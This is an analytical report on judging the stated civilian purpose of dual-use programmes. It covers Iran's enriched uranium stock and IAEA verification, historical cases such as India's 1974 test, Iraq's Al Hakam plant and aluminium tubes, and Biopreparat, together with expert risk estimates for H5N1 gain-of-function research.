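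Naval reactors could explain a larger stock, since some run on highly enriched uranium, according to ECFR's guide. Iranian officials have occasionally talked about nuclear propulsion for ships. But none of the 22 nuclear facilities that the IAEA lists as declared by Iran is a naval reactor or a prototype of one, so the stock would be many years early. If the ships were warships, the purpose would not be civilian either. Standard safeguards agreements let a state withdraw material from inspection for such a use, so the stock would be harder to monitor if this explanation were true.

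Bargaining is a better explanation for Iran's production of 60% enriched uranium. *Why is Iran producing 60 per cent-enriched uranium?* (2021), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) a few weeks after production began, interpreted the move as a message that Iran had gone as far as it could without making weapons-grade uranium. The technical evidence for this was good. Iran started at 9 grams an hour and almost immediately announced that it would cut this to 5. It also planned to feed the tails from the 60% stage, which were still fairly enriched, into another cascade making 20% uranium for the Tehran reactor. SIPRI inferred that Iran had slowed production so that the 20% stage could absorb the tails, and that Iran cared more about showing it could make 60% uranium than about having any.

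That was a reasonable conclusion in 2021, but Iran's later behaviour does not match it. The 185 kg it made in a quarter of 2025 is more than 80 grams an hour, about sixteen times the reduced rate. The flow between the two stages had also reversed. By then, according to the Arms Control Association, Iran was using 20% uranium as feed to make 60%. A demonstration needs only a few grams, so SIPRI's narrower version of the bargaining explanation does not fit the later period. Bargaining more broadly remains a possible explanation, because leverage grows with the stock.

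SIPRI also wrote that uranium enriched to 60% could not make a useful explosive. Lyman (2025), in *Iran can still build nuclear weapons without further enrichment*, disagrees, and has the better case. The IAEA treats all uranium enriched to 20% or above as usable in a weapon without more enrichment, and the Hiroshima bomb used uranium enriched to about 80%. Lyman estimates that 408 kg at 60% could make six or seven bombs similar in design to the Nagasaki bomb, compared with nine or ten if Iran first enriched it to 90%. The 60% bombs would be heavier and probably less powerful. A government that stopped at 60% to show restraint was therefore much closer to a bomb than its message implied.

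Hedging and bargaining therefore both explain the stock better than medical use does. Iran could have both motives, because a stock that frightens other governments is useful in negotiations and would also be useful in a crisis. Hossein Abniki, a former Iranian nuclear official quoted by Baghishov (2025), said that Iran needed enrichment at 3.5%, 20% and 60% for purposes that were both peaceful and strategic.

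### How the 2015 agreement set its limits

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal had to turn "practical needs" into numerical limits. For 15 years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, only at Natanz, and hold no more than 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to that level or the equivalent in other forms. For ten years, it would enrich with no more than 5,060 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges. Fuel assemblies from Russia did not count towards the 300 kg.

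Only the first of these numbers follows from a reactor's needs, since 3.67% is an ordinary enrichment level for power-reactor fuel. An IR-1 delivers a little under 1 SWU a year, so the permitted machines could deliver about 4,500 SWU a year, less than 4% of what Bushehr uses. The negotiators based the other limits on breakout time, which the American government wanted to be at least a year. At 4,500 SWU a year, making enough material for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 13 months. Using the permitted stock would have shortened that somewhat, but the stock was less than a third of the low-enriched uranium needed for a bomb.

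The agreement thus left Iran with a plant far too small for its declared purpose. A civilian planner would have closed it or made it many times larger. The result was poor by the consistency test but good by the measure of danger. The negotiators accepted the poor fit because they had strong monitoring. The IAEA (2024) lists daily access on request to the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow among its tasks under the deal.

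Iran's proposal of February 2026 instead based the scale of enrichment on its ten-year reactor plan, with enrichment to resume after a pause of several years. The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) reports that Iran put the need at 30 cascades of IR-6 centrifuges enriching to as much as 20%, and describes this as inflated. With 170 machines in a cascade and 5 SWU a year from each, the plant would do about 25,000 SWU a year, enough for some 95 reactors like the research reactor in Tehran. Larger research reactors would use more, and each new one needs a full first load of fuel, but Iran could hardly have built enough of them in ten years to need that capacity. Iran did offer not to accumulate enriched gas, which would have removed the shortcuts in the lower rows of the table of starting materials, but the plant could still have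 made material for five bombs a year from natural uranium.

Limits based on need are only as reliable as the owner's own forecast of that need. Limits based on breakout time don't rely on this forecast, but they have little to do with what a civilian industry requires, so an owner can fairly complain that they keep its industry too small to be worth having.

### What inspectors can establish

Inspectors start from what a state declares. Under the standard agreement for NPT members without nuclear weapons, the state reports its nuclear material and the design of its plants. Inspectors check that these reports are correct by weighing containers, analysing samples, sealing stores and reviewing camera footage. For each facility they calculate

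unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The gap between recorded and measured uranium is almost never exactly zero, because scales are imperfect and uranium sticks to the inside of pipes. Inspectors look for a gap too large for measurement error to explain. They decide how much effort to put into inspections based on the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, which Lyman converts to 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90% or 41.7 kg enriched to 60%.

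A declaration can be correct but incomplete, because a state might account for every gram at its known plants while running another that inspectors don't know about. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement, gives inspectors information about mines, research and centrifuge manufacturing, and short-notice access to places where the state has declared no nuclear material. They can wipe surfaces there for dust, since a few particles of uranium at an undeclared enrichment level can reveal work that stopped years earlier. In states without the protocol, the IAEA normally draws conclusions only about declared material.

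The agency also evaluates each state as a whole. Its analysts combine inspection results with satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and information from governments, and look for anything that does not fit the programme the state describes. They then list the plausible routes the state could take to get material for a weapon, a method called acquisition path analysis. One route for Iran would be to remove 60% uranium from storage, enrich it in a small hidden plant and convert it to metal. Another would be to make all the material from undeclared ore. The analysts estimate how long each step would take and direct inspections to the steps they most need to catch early.

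By design, path analysis excludes whether the state wants to take any of these routes. It shows that a short route gives inspectors little to detect. When hidden enrichment takes one cascade and a few weeks, inspectors have the best chance of catching it when someone moves the canisters.

None of these methods measures peaceful intent. A finding of non-diversion means that declared material is where the state says it is, or that the state used it as it said. The IAEA had itself verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% and estimated the rest from operating records. Even accounting this thorough did not show outsiders what the uranium was for.

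Governments that agreed on the measurements still disagreed about the purpose. Just Security's *Why War?* (2025) reports that American intelligence agencies said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a bomb, while Israeli analysts concluded from the same information that it was racing towards one. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, compared Iran to a football team that had moved 99 yards down the field and could not claim that it did not intend to score. The comparison holds only if the sole reason to get close to a bomb is to build one, but a government that is hedging, or that wants something to trade, has good reason to stop just short.

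### Iran's weapons work before 2003

The best evidence of a military purpose in Iran comes from investigations of weapons-related work rather than from comparing centrifuges with reactors. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, the IAEA assessed in 2015 that Iran had an organised weapons effort until 2003, that some relevant work continued until 2009, and that there was no credible evidence of any after that. The agency examined work on detonators, explosive tests and computer models of a nuclear explosion, and judged that Iran had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some of the relevant skills. American intelligence agencies had also concluded in 2007 that the organised programme ended in 2003.

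Unlike an oversized stock, such work helps distinguish a weapons programme from hedging, but the evidence is old. It should raise an outsider's starting probability of a weapons programme, and it makes innocent explanations of later activity harder to accept on trust, but it does not show when any new decision was made. Witkoff said in March 2026 that Iran had been testing for weapons since 2003, the opposite of what both assessments found.

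The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) linked undeclared nuclear material and activities at three places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. It found that Iran had not given technically credible explanations for them. Eslami's claim that all Iran's facilities have been under IAEA supervision is hard to reconcile with these findings.

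Iran might refuse to explain because it is protecting a current programme. It might also want to avoid admitting that it lied for two decades, or to keep the names of its scientists from Israel, which killed at least 14 of them in June 2025. Whatever the reason, inspectors cannot establish that Iran's present declaration is complete unless they know what equipment and material the old programme had.

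### Verification since the bombing

Iran had restricted inspections well before it was bombed. When it stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, inspectors also lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges, so they could count the machines only after Iran installed them. The Arms Control Association says Iran was known to be able to make centrifuges faster than it was installing them, so it may have an unrecorded reserve.

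The attacks of June 2025 ended most of the inspectors' remaining access. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting the bombed sites, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. Inspectors did return to facilities that had not been bombed, and in December they examined the shielded rooms at the Tehran reactor. Inspections stopped again when the United States and Israel resumed their attacks on 28 February 2026.

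An agreement seemed close for a few weeks. On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium with the IAEA supervising. Grossi said that inspections were "going to happen", according to WSOC-TV's *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026). On 8 July President Trump declared the memorandum over.

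By December inspectors could still visit only Bushehr. They checked its inventory in September and October and prepared to verify used fuel before it goes into dry storage in 2027, according to the IAEA's November report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian. Bushehr is a power station that uses Russian fuel, and its civilian use is the easiest in Iran to confirm.

The agency said in that report that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as quoted in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Tabnak correctly pointed out that this does not prove any material was diverted. Grossi told reporters on 18 November that the agency could not say where the material was or what had happened to it, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

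Satellite imagery can only partly replace inspections. Early in 2026 the agency saw regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored 20% and 60% enriched uranium, but guards, repair crews or people removing canisters could all have produced it. The agency also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow but could not confirm its purpose without going there, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Seeing no activity is a little more informative. In October Grossi saw no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged sites, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. This is evidence against a large effort at known locations, but not against a small one elsewhere.

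Iran gives security reasons for keeping inspectors out. Eslami says the IAEA must first condemn the attacks. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi said the request to see damaged sites was probably meant to measure how well American weapons worked. Whatever the agency's motive, an inspector's report on a bombed plant would show the attackers what had survived. Vaynman and Volpe's point that nuclear plants are fairly safe to open to inspectors no longer holds once an enemy is choosing targets among them. An innocent government under threat might well refuse too, so refusal at the bombed sites is weak evidence of a weapons programme. Refusal is harder to excuse at the Tehran reactor, which the IAEA lists as undamaged in the June 2025 attacks and which inspectors visited six months later.

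Delay also makes the answer less certain. Inspectors call an unbroken record of seals, cameras and measurements "continuity of knowledge". For the 60% uranium, that record stopped in June 2025. The IAEA and Western governments believed in February 2026 that most of the stock was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. If inspectors return, they will have to find the canisters, measure what is in them and compare the total with 440.9 kg. One significant quantity at 60% is less than a tenth of that. Iran could honestly report losing a significant quantity under the rubble, and inspectors might not be able to tell whether the missing canisters had been crushed or carried away.

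## Past programmes: how the tests did once the purpose was known

Political scientists have tried to estimate from the record since 1945 how often programmes that governments called civilian turned out to serve weapons. An outsider could use these estimates as a starting probability, but they differ, mostly because the researchers count different things as a civilian programme.

### Civilian help and civilian reactors

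*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000 in which one country promised another nuclear technology, material or know-how for peaceful use. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they faced a security threat. Even help that looked innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the risk.

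Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), contains an earlier version of the study with the working shown. For each country and year, he added up all the agreements that had promised it help so far. He then estimated how the total affected its hazard rate, meaning the chance that it would start a weapons programme that year if it had not already done so. He allowed for differences in wealth, industry, military disputes, alliances, democracy and trade. Each extra agreement went with a hazard about 11% higher. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, the year in which he dates the start of its weapons programme, so its hazard had become about 2.3 times as high. (He gives an increase of 88%, which adds up the eight increases instead of compounding them.)

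Other factors raised the hazard far more, by 868% for a long-standing military rival and 325% for a basic industrial capacity. The link with agreements is also statistically uncertain. In the three fullest models that use one of his two lists of weapons programmes, it is significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a link this strong up to one time in ten. The number of agreements is also a crude measure of help. By 2000 Luxembourg had received 63 agreements and India 39, presumably because agreements with the European Community covered all its members.

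*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) looks at power reactors instead of agreements. Its data cover about 6,200 country-years (one country in one year) from 1954 to 2000. Countries with a power reactor running or under construction started a weapons programme in 0.51% of country-years, compared with 0.20% for other countries. The 0.51% represents only about four countries, because there were just 780 country-years with such a reactor. If only running reactors count, the difference reverses, to 0.17% with a reactor and 0.25% without, and the 0.17% represents a single country, Argentina.

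Miller then ran nine statistical models with different measures and controls. Energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of seeking weapons in seven of them, but he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero in any of the nine. When he controlled for wealth and industry, having a reactor running or under construction was associated with 40% higher odds of seeking a bomb, while having an industrial base was associated with odds seven times as high. He concedes that energy and weapons programmes are both too rare for the tests to be powerful. The study therefore can't rule out that an energy programme doubles the risk.

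Miller offers two reasons why the risk might be small even though reactors bring skills and plutonium. Foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors watch an energy programme closely, so they are more likely to notice a weapons programme beside it. A country with an energy programme also has more to lose from sanctions. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

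A government that expects this scrutiny may prefer to do without an energy programme. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely in secret. A CIA report of 1983 found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq" and judged that Iraq would need a large reactor from abroad to build a bomb. The analysts were watching declared civilian plants, but Iraq was pursuing a bomb through secret enrichment. Miller writes that by 1990 Iraq was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon. No test of a stated purpose could have caught this work, because Iraq had not declared it.

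### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The findings are compatible because Fuhrmann's agreements include ones for research reactors, training and plans that were never carried out. Miller lists 24 countries that signed agreements about nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Iraq and Libya are on that list, and both sought weapons. They therefore strengthen Fuhrmann's link between peaceful help and nuclear weapons, while Miller counts them among the countries that sought weapons without an energy programme.

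Peaceful nuclear help may lead countries to seek weapons, but seeking weapons may also lead countries to get peaceful help. Fuhrmann's dissertation found that countries already seeking weapons were more likely to receive such help, probably because they went looking for it. Which came first matters a great deal to a supplier who wants to know whether a sale would tempt an innocent buyer, but it matters less to an outsider judging the buyer's purpose, who can use the association either way.

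Miller's lists also give a rough base rate for how often countries with power reactors went on to seek nuclear weapons. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had a power reactor running or under construction and never sought weapons, while five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) had one before they began to seek them. That is five out of 33, or 15%. Of the 24 countries that signed power agreements but built nothing, another five, or 21%, sought weapons. The groups are too small for the gap between 15% and 21% to show a real difference. The 15% is approximate because it counts Czechoslovakia and both its successors, and because work on Iran's reactor had stopped when its weapons programme began. Most of the five countries with reactors did not use them as cover.

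The rate could rise if the restraints Miller describes weaken. CNAS, an American think tank, warned in June 2026 that the United States was losing its ability to use nuclear sales to discourage weapons programmes, and that sanctions would probably become less effective too.

### Enrichment and reprocessing

The figures are much worse for countries that can make bomb material. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, catalogued every enrichment and reprocessing plant they could find from 1939 to 2012, requiring at least two independent sources for each. They found 241 plants in 31 countries. Ten of those countries built nuclear weapons, and 22 had at least one plant with a military purpose. They counted a plant as military if it belonged to a weapons programme, its owner intended it to make bomb material, or the armed forces helped to build or run it.

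An outsider who knew only that a country had such a plant could therefore start by assuming about a 70% chance that the plant had served a military purpose at some time. This would be too high for most present disputes, because the 22 include the United States and the Soviet Union, which built their first plants for bombs and never claimed otherwise. About 40% of all the plants were small laboratory facilities.

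Secrecy separates the countries better. Twenty-one of the 31 built at least one plant secretly, and Fuhrmann and Tkach think that all 21 arguably had weapons programmes. If so, only one of the ten countries that built everything openly had a plant with a military purpose. The comparison is partly circular, since a researcher who learns that a plant was secret will be more likely to classify it as military. Secrecy is also harder to judge at the time than afterwards, because an outsider can see that a country's known plants are open but not whether it has others.

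Fuhrmann and Tkach also found that between 1945 and 2000, a country with a working enrichment or reprocessing plant and no bomb was nearly 40% less likely to be the target of a military dispute than a similar country without such a plant. They treat this as preliminary, and countries with these plants may have been safer for other reasons. But a government that believed a plant would make it safer would have a motive to hedge by building one, even if it never meant to build a weapon.

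The historical rate may overstate the danger from newer plants, because some countries now have a civilian reason to build them. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and the American ban on Russian uranium has led countries to consider building their own plants to protect against a shortage.

### India's "peaceful" explosion

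In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test a peaceful experiment with possible uses in mining and moving earth. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water, which let it run on natural uranium. India had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes.

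Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of intelligence failures, studied this aid in *The Buddha Smiles* (1978 version reprinted in Zarate and Sokolski 2009, *Nuclear Heuristics*). She found that both suppliers had seen the problem coming and had announced before the test that "exclusively peaceful applications" ruled out explosives of any kind. Canada repeated this many times in private. But neither supplier insisted that India agree in public or told India not to stockpile plutonium. India could therefore keep to its own reading of "peaceful", in which an explosive for digging canals was as acceptable as a reactor.

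Outsiders could also have tested the purpose of the plutonium. India finished a plant to separate it in 1964 and said the plutonium would fuel future breeder reactors. Its first breeder, a small experimental one, started up two decades later, in 1985. That gap was only a modest reason for suspicion, because governments in Europe and America were also separating plutonium for breeders that arrived late or never. The necessity test would have given a clearer result, because India could have run CIRUS for research and left the plutonium in the used fuel until a breeder was ready for it.

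The device itself was easier to judge. A nuclear explosive for mining can also destroy a city, so its physical features are not evidence for one purpose over the other. Raja Ramanna, who led the scientific team, said in 1997 that the 1974 test was of a bomb and was "not all that peaceful". India openly tested weapons in 1998. But it seems not to have had a usable arsenal until the late 1980s or later, so for more than a decade after 1974 its behaviour fitted hedging better than a determined weapons programme.

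Wohlstetter concluded that suppliers should not have relied on India's intentions even if they were sincere when the reactor arrived. Peaceful aid makes a bomb cheaper, quicker to build and easier to conceal, so a government can more easily change its mind. India had a reason to change its mind after China tested a bomb in 1964. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union for protection against nuclear attack and got nothing substantial. Wohlstetter warned that the same reasoning applied to Japan, Sweden and West Germany, whose intentions she called exemplary. None of them has built a bomb since, which is compatible with her argument because she was describing a risk, not predicting what they would do.

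The explosion changed American policy. Daniel Poneman, then deputy energy secretary, recalled in the National Research Council's *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2011) that the explosion challenged the assumption that countries could safely share civilian fuel technology. In 1977 President Carter stopped the reprocessing of civilian fuel in the United States and urged other governments to do the same, but France, Japan, Russia and Britain continued reprocessing.

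### Animal feed at Al Hakam

The consistency test had its clearest success in biology. After the 1991 Gulf War, UNSCOM, the UN commission responsible for disarming Iraq, inspected Al Hakam, a plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad that Iraq said was for making animal feed from microbes. Inspectors saw bunkers, heavy security and widely separated buildings, which a feed factory does not need, though a government that had just fought two wars might protect one anyway. The economics were also poor, since European companies had given up on similar feed when soya stayed cheaper. That was weak evidence too, because the Soviet Union made microbial feed on a large scale to import less fodder.

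The size of one purchase exposed Iraq's false explanation. UNSCOM learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, a nutrient mixture for growing bacteria, in 1988. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, which use it to identify infections. In April 1995 UNSCOM reported to the Security Council that Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. The order would have lasted them about two centuries, but the medium keeps for only a few years.

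Iraq said it had ordered so much growth medium by mistake. A clerk could have entered the wrong quantity, but that would not explain the packaging. The medium came in drums of 25 kg or more, while hospital laboratories buy it in small jars because it spoils once opened. The packaging was therefore a largely independent finding. About 17 tonnes of medium were also missing, and Iraq said that rioters in 1991 had destroyed medium it had sent to regional hospitals.

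In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents for weapons, with Al Hakam as its main production site. In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads. UNSCOM had Al Hakam demolished in 1996.

Iraq never accounted convincingly for the missing 17 tonnes, and before the invasion of 2003 American and British officials cited the gap as a sign that it might still have biological weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks of agent in 1991 and 1992. The comparison with hospital needs had correctly shown that the stated purpose was false, but it could not show what Iraq still had several years later, and records are often bad after a war whether or not a government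 is hiding anything.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s, around when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Officially it was a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. It did make them, but its main task was to develop biological weapons and prepare to produce them in large quantities. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later put its staff at more than 30,000.

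Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, particularly after anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but the anthrax had leaked from an army laboratory, so even a correct explanation would not have exposed Biopreparat. Biopreparat's civilian cover lasted until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for medicine, but their hosts denied any weapons work. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

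The consistency test might have worked if anyone had been able to apply it. Some of Biopreparat's plants could produce far more than any plausible demand for vaccines, but outsiders did not know their capacity, and the convention provided no inspectors. Satellite photographs showed buildings that could have been pharmaceutical factories, and some of them were in fact pharmaceutical factories. The economic test would have been useless even with full accounts, because Soviet planners set prices by decree and ran much of ordinary industry at a loss.

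Pasechnik could say what the work was for because he had directed some of it. But defectors are hard to depend on, because it took about 15 years for one with this knowledge to come forward, and defectors can lie. An Iraqi defector invented a story about mobile biological weapons plants and told it to German intelligence, and American officials used it in the case for war in 2003.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

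In 2001 intelligence agencies discovered that Iraq was trying to buy up to 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, and stopped a shipment in Jordan. Iraq later said the tubes were for artillery rockets, a military but non-nuclear purpose. Analysts had to decide whether the tubes were really for uranium centrifuges, and they reasoned as they would have about a stated civilian purpose.

The CIA argued that the tubes did not match their stated purpose. Iraq had specified an expensive alloy and very exact dimensions, which seemed unnecessary for a simple rocket, and had tried to conceal the purchase. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies told Congress in a formal assessment that most of them thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and they cited the tubes as leading evidence. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were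 probably not for centrifuges, and the State Department's analysts agreed.

The Energy Department's experts had considered both explanations, rockets and centrifuges. They found that the tubes matched the size of a rocket Iraq had been making for years, and would have made poor centrifuges without much more work. The CIA had focused on how the tubes differed from an ideal rocket part, and underrated how much more they differed from an ideal centrifuge part.

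Iraq's secrecy about buying the aluminium tubes was weak evidence that they were for centrifuges, because UN sanctions also barred Iraq from importing them for rockets. The specifications were exacting because Iraqi engineers had kept tightening them to try to fix the rockets' poor accuracy. In March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, IAEA inspectors who had returned to Iraq reported that they had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that the tubes were for rockets.

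### States that enriched uranium and built no bomb

Any test that treats enrichment as suspicious should also be tried on countries that enrich uranium and have no weapons. Germany and the Netherlands pass most easily. Their plants belong to Urenco, a company they set up with Britain in 1970 that sells enrichment to power companies in many countries. Urenco built its plants openly, and its output matches its customers' orders. Neither country has a weapons programme half a century after founding the company.

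The Dutch government was sincere about its civilian purpose, but its programme still helped other countries towards nuclear weapons. In the early 1970s, A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch company that helped develop Urenco's centrifuges. He took designs home to Pakistan, which used them to make material for its bombs, and he later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

If outsiders had treated Japan's uneconomic enrichment and reprocessing as proof of a weapons programme, they would have been wrong for decades. They still can't rule out the possibility that Japan keeps these capabilities partly to have the option of building weapons later.

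Brazil is harder to classify. Its navy developed centrifuges secretly under military rule, and Miller's data list the country as having sought weapons. The standard dates for that effort are 1978 to 1990, when a new civilian president ended it. Brazil now enriches uranium with centrifuges from the same programme, under inspection by the IAEA and an agency it shares with Argentina. An outsider who distrusted Brazil because of the programme's history would have been right in 1985 but wrong in 2005.

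### Hits, misses and false alarms

The table adds another case that Miller describes. North Korea long expressed an interest in nuclear electricity, but it built its reactors secretly, and satellite pictures in the early 2000s showed that they were not connected to power lines. The programme clearly failed the consistency test, but the satellite evidence came late, since the IAEA had already concluded in 1992 that North Korea had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

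| Case | What the tests showed, or would have | What proved true | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's plutonium, before 1974 | Separated long before any breeder could use it | Used in a nuclear explosive | Hit, but only in hindsight |
| North Korea's reactors | No power lines | Made plutonium for weapons | Hit, but late |
| Iraq's growth medium, 1995 | About 200 years' supply for hospitals | Bought for biological weapons | Hit |
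| Iraq's enrichment in the 1980s | Nothing declared to test | Weapons programme | Miss |
| Biopreparat, 1970s and 1980s | Too little information to test | Weapons programme | Miss |
| Iraq's aluminium tubes, 2002 | CIA judged them too good for rockets | Rockets | False alarm |
| Iraq's missing growth medium, 2003 | Records did not balance | Agent probably destroyed by 1992 | False alarm |
| Japan's enrichment and reprocessing | Large losses | No bomb | False alarm if read as proof of a weapons programme |
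| German and Dutch enrichment | Output matched real customers | No bomb | Correctly cleared |

These nine cases are not a sound basis for calculating a success rate. They are famous because someone eventually exposed the truth or made a serious mistake. The table understates the misses because it can't include programmes whose real purpose is still hidden. It also leaves out hundreds of ordinary factories and laboratories that inspectors correctly cleared. Four of the nine cases concern Iraq, and the judgements in them influenced one another. Analysts missed Iraq's enrichment programme in the 1980s, which made them readier to believe in another one in 2002.

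The purpose of a past programme can also be uncertain, even in hindsight. The two lists of weapons programmes that Fuhrmann used differ on whether Libya, Romania, Sweden, Taiwan and Yugoslavia ever had one. Miller notes that scholars still disagree about whether Argentina wanted a bomb, although its programme ended in 1990.

Hindsight makes the relevant evidence easy to pick out. In her earlier study of Pearl Harbor, which Zarate and Sokolski also discuss, Roberta Wohlstetter found that the signs of a Japanese attack looked unmistakable only afterwards. At the time they were mixed in with a large number of other reports, many of which supported the wrong conclusion. India's early plutonium programme stands out now because India tested a nuclear device in 1974, but in 1964 it was one of several around the world, and most of the others never led to a bomb.

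## Expert assessments of risk and benefit in pathogen research

Few people doubt that scientists who modify dangerous viruses want to prevent disease, and their work usually fits that purpose. The dispute is therefore over whether the knowledge gained justifies the risk of an accident or theft that could start a pandemic. The Biological Weapons Convention does not address that question. Governments have turned to panels of experts to answer it, most often for gain-of-function research, which involves experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful.

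### Bird flu in ferrets

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. The US government had funded the work.

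*COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that both laboratories were looking for genetic markers that health officials could watch for in wild viruses. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the American government, at first recommended against publication because it feared someone could use the details to make a weapon. In early 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but it lasted more than eight months. The board later supported publishing fuller versions of both papers, and they appeared that year.

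In 2014 attention moved from misuse to accidents, after staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) mishandled anthrax and H5N1. That October the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful in mammals or more transmissible through the air. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) reports that the pause affected 18 of the more than 250 National Institutes of Health (NIH) projects on these viruses.

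### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

Lipsitch and Inglesby, two public health researchers, supported the pause and published a sample calculation of the risk from making bird flu transmissible:

expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads worldwide × number of people infected × share of them who die

From 2004 to 2010, American laboratories that handled the most dangerous germs reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in about 2,044 laboratory-years. That is 0.2% per laboratory-year. The simulation in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* suggested a 10–20% chance that such an infection would spread widely, and simpler models gave 5–60%. Multiplying the infection rate by the wider range gives a 0.01–0.1% chance of starting a pandemic in each laboratory-year.

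Past flu pandemics infected 24–38% of the world's people. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the new strain would kill between 1% and 60% of those it infected, and estimated a death toll of 2 million to 1.4 billion. The lower figure appears to be an error, because their own inputs give about 17 million. Their final range, 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year, is consistent with 17 million. Using a second set of accident records, which counted hours worked, they estimated 10,000 to 10 million deaths per full-time worker per year.

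Fouchier's *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (January 2015) started from the same American records and adjusted for his own laboratory, to which ten people had access. The table shows how much each adjustment lowers the risk.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Basis | Risk divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Count only viral infections, and only ten workers | No viral infections among those reported | 14 |
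| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | His assumption | 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | 65% effectiveness in the general population | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 80% effectiveness | 5 |
| Infected staff give off less virus | His assumption, citing studies of vaccines and drugs | 100 |
| Quarantine after any exposure | One contact or none instead of about 100 | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | His assumption | 2 |

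Together these make the risk about 40 million times smaller than in Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation. Fouchier concluded that an infection followed by onward spread would happen less than once in 33 billion years. He did not calculate expected deaths, but combining his probability with Lipsitch and Inglesby's worst case of 1.4 billion deaths gives at most 0.04 expected deaths per laboratory-year. He also thought that death toll was unrealistic, so his own figure would be lower.

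Disagreement over how deadly the virus would be explains little of the gap, because a fatality rate of 1% instead of 60% changes the estimate only 60-fold. Most of the gap comes from the factor of 10 for laboratory precautions and the two factors of 100, which multiply to 100,000. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how well each safety measure works, and called his figures conservative.

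Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called both the factor of 10 and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They estimated from clinical data that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. They added that the American infection rate came largely from workers who had vaccines and prompt treatment, and that Fouchier had therefore counted some of the protection twice.

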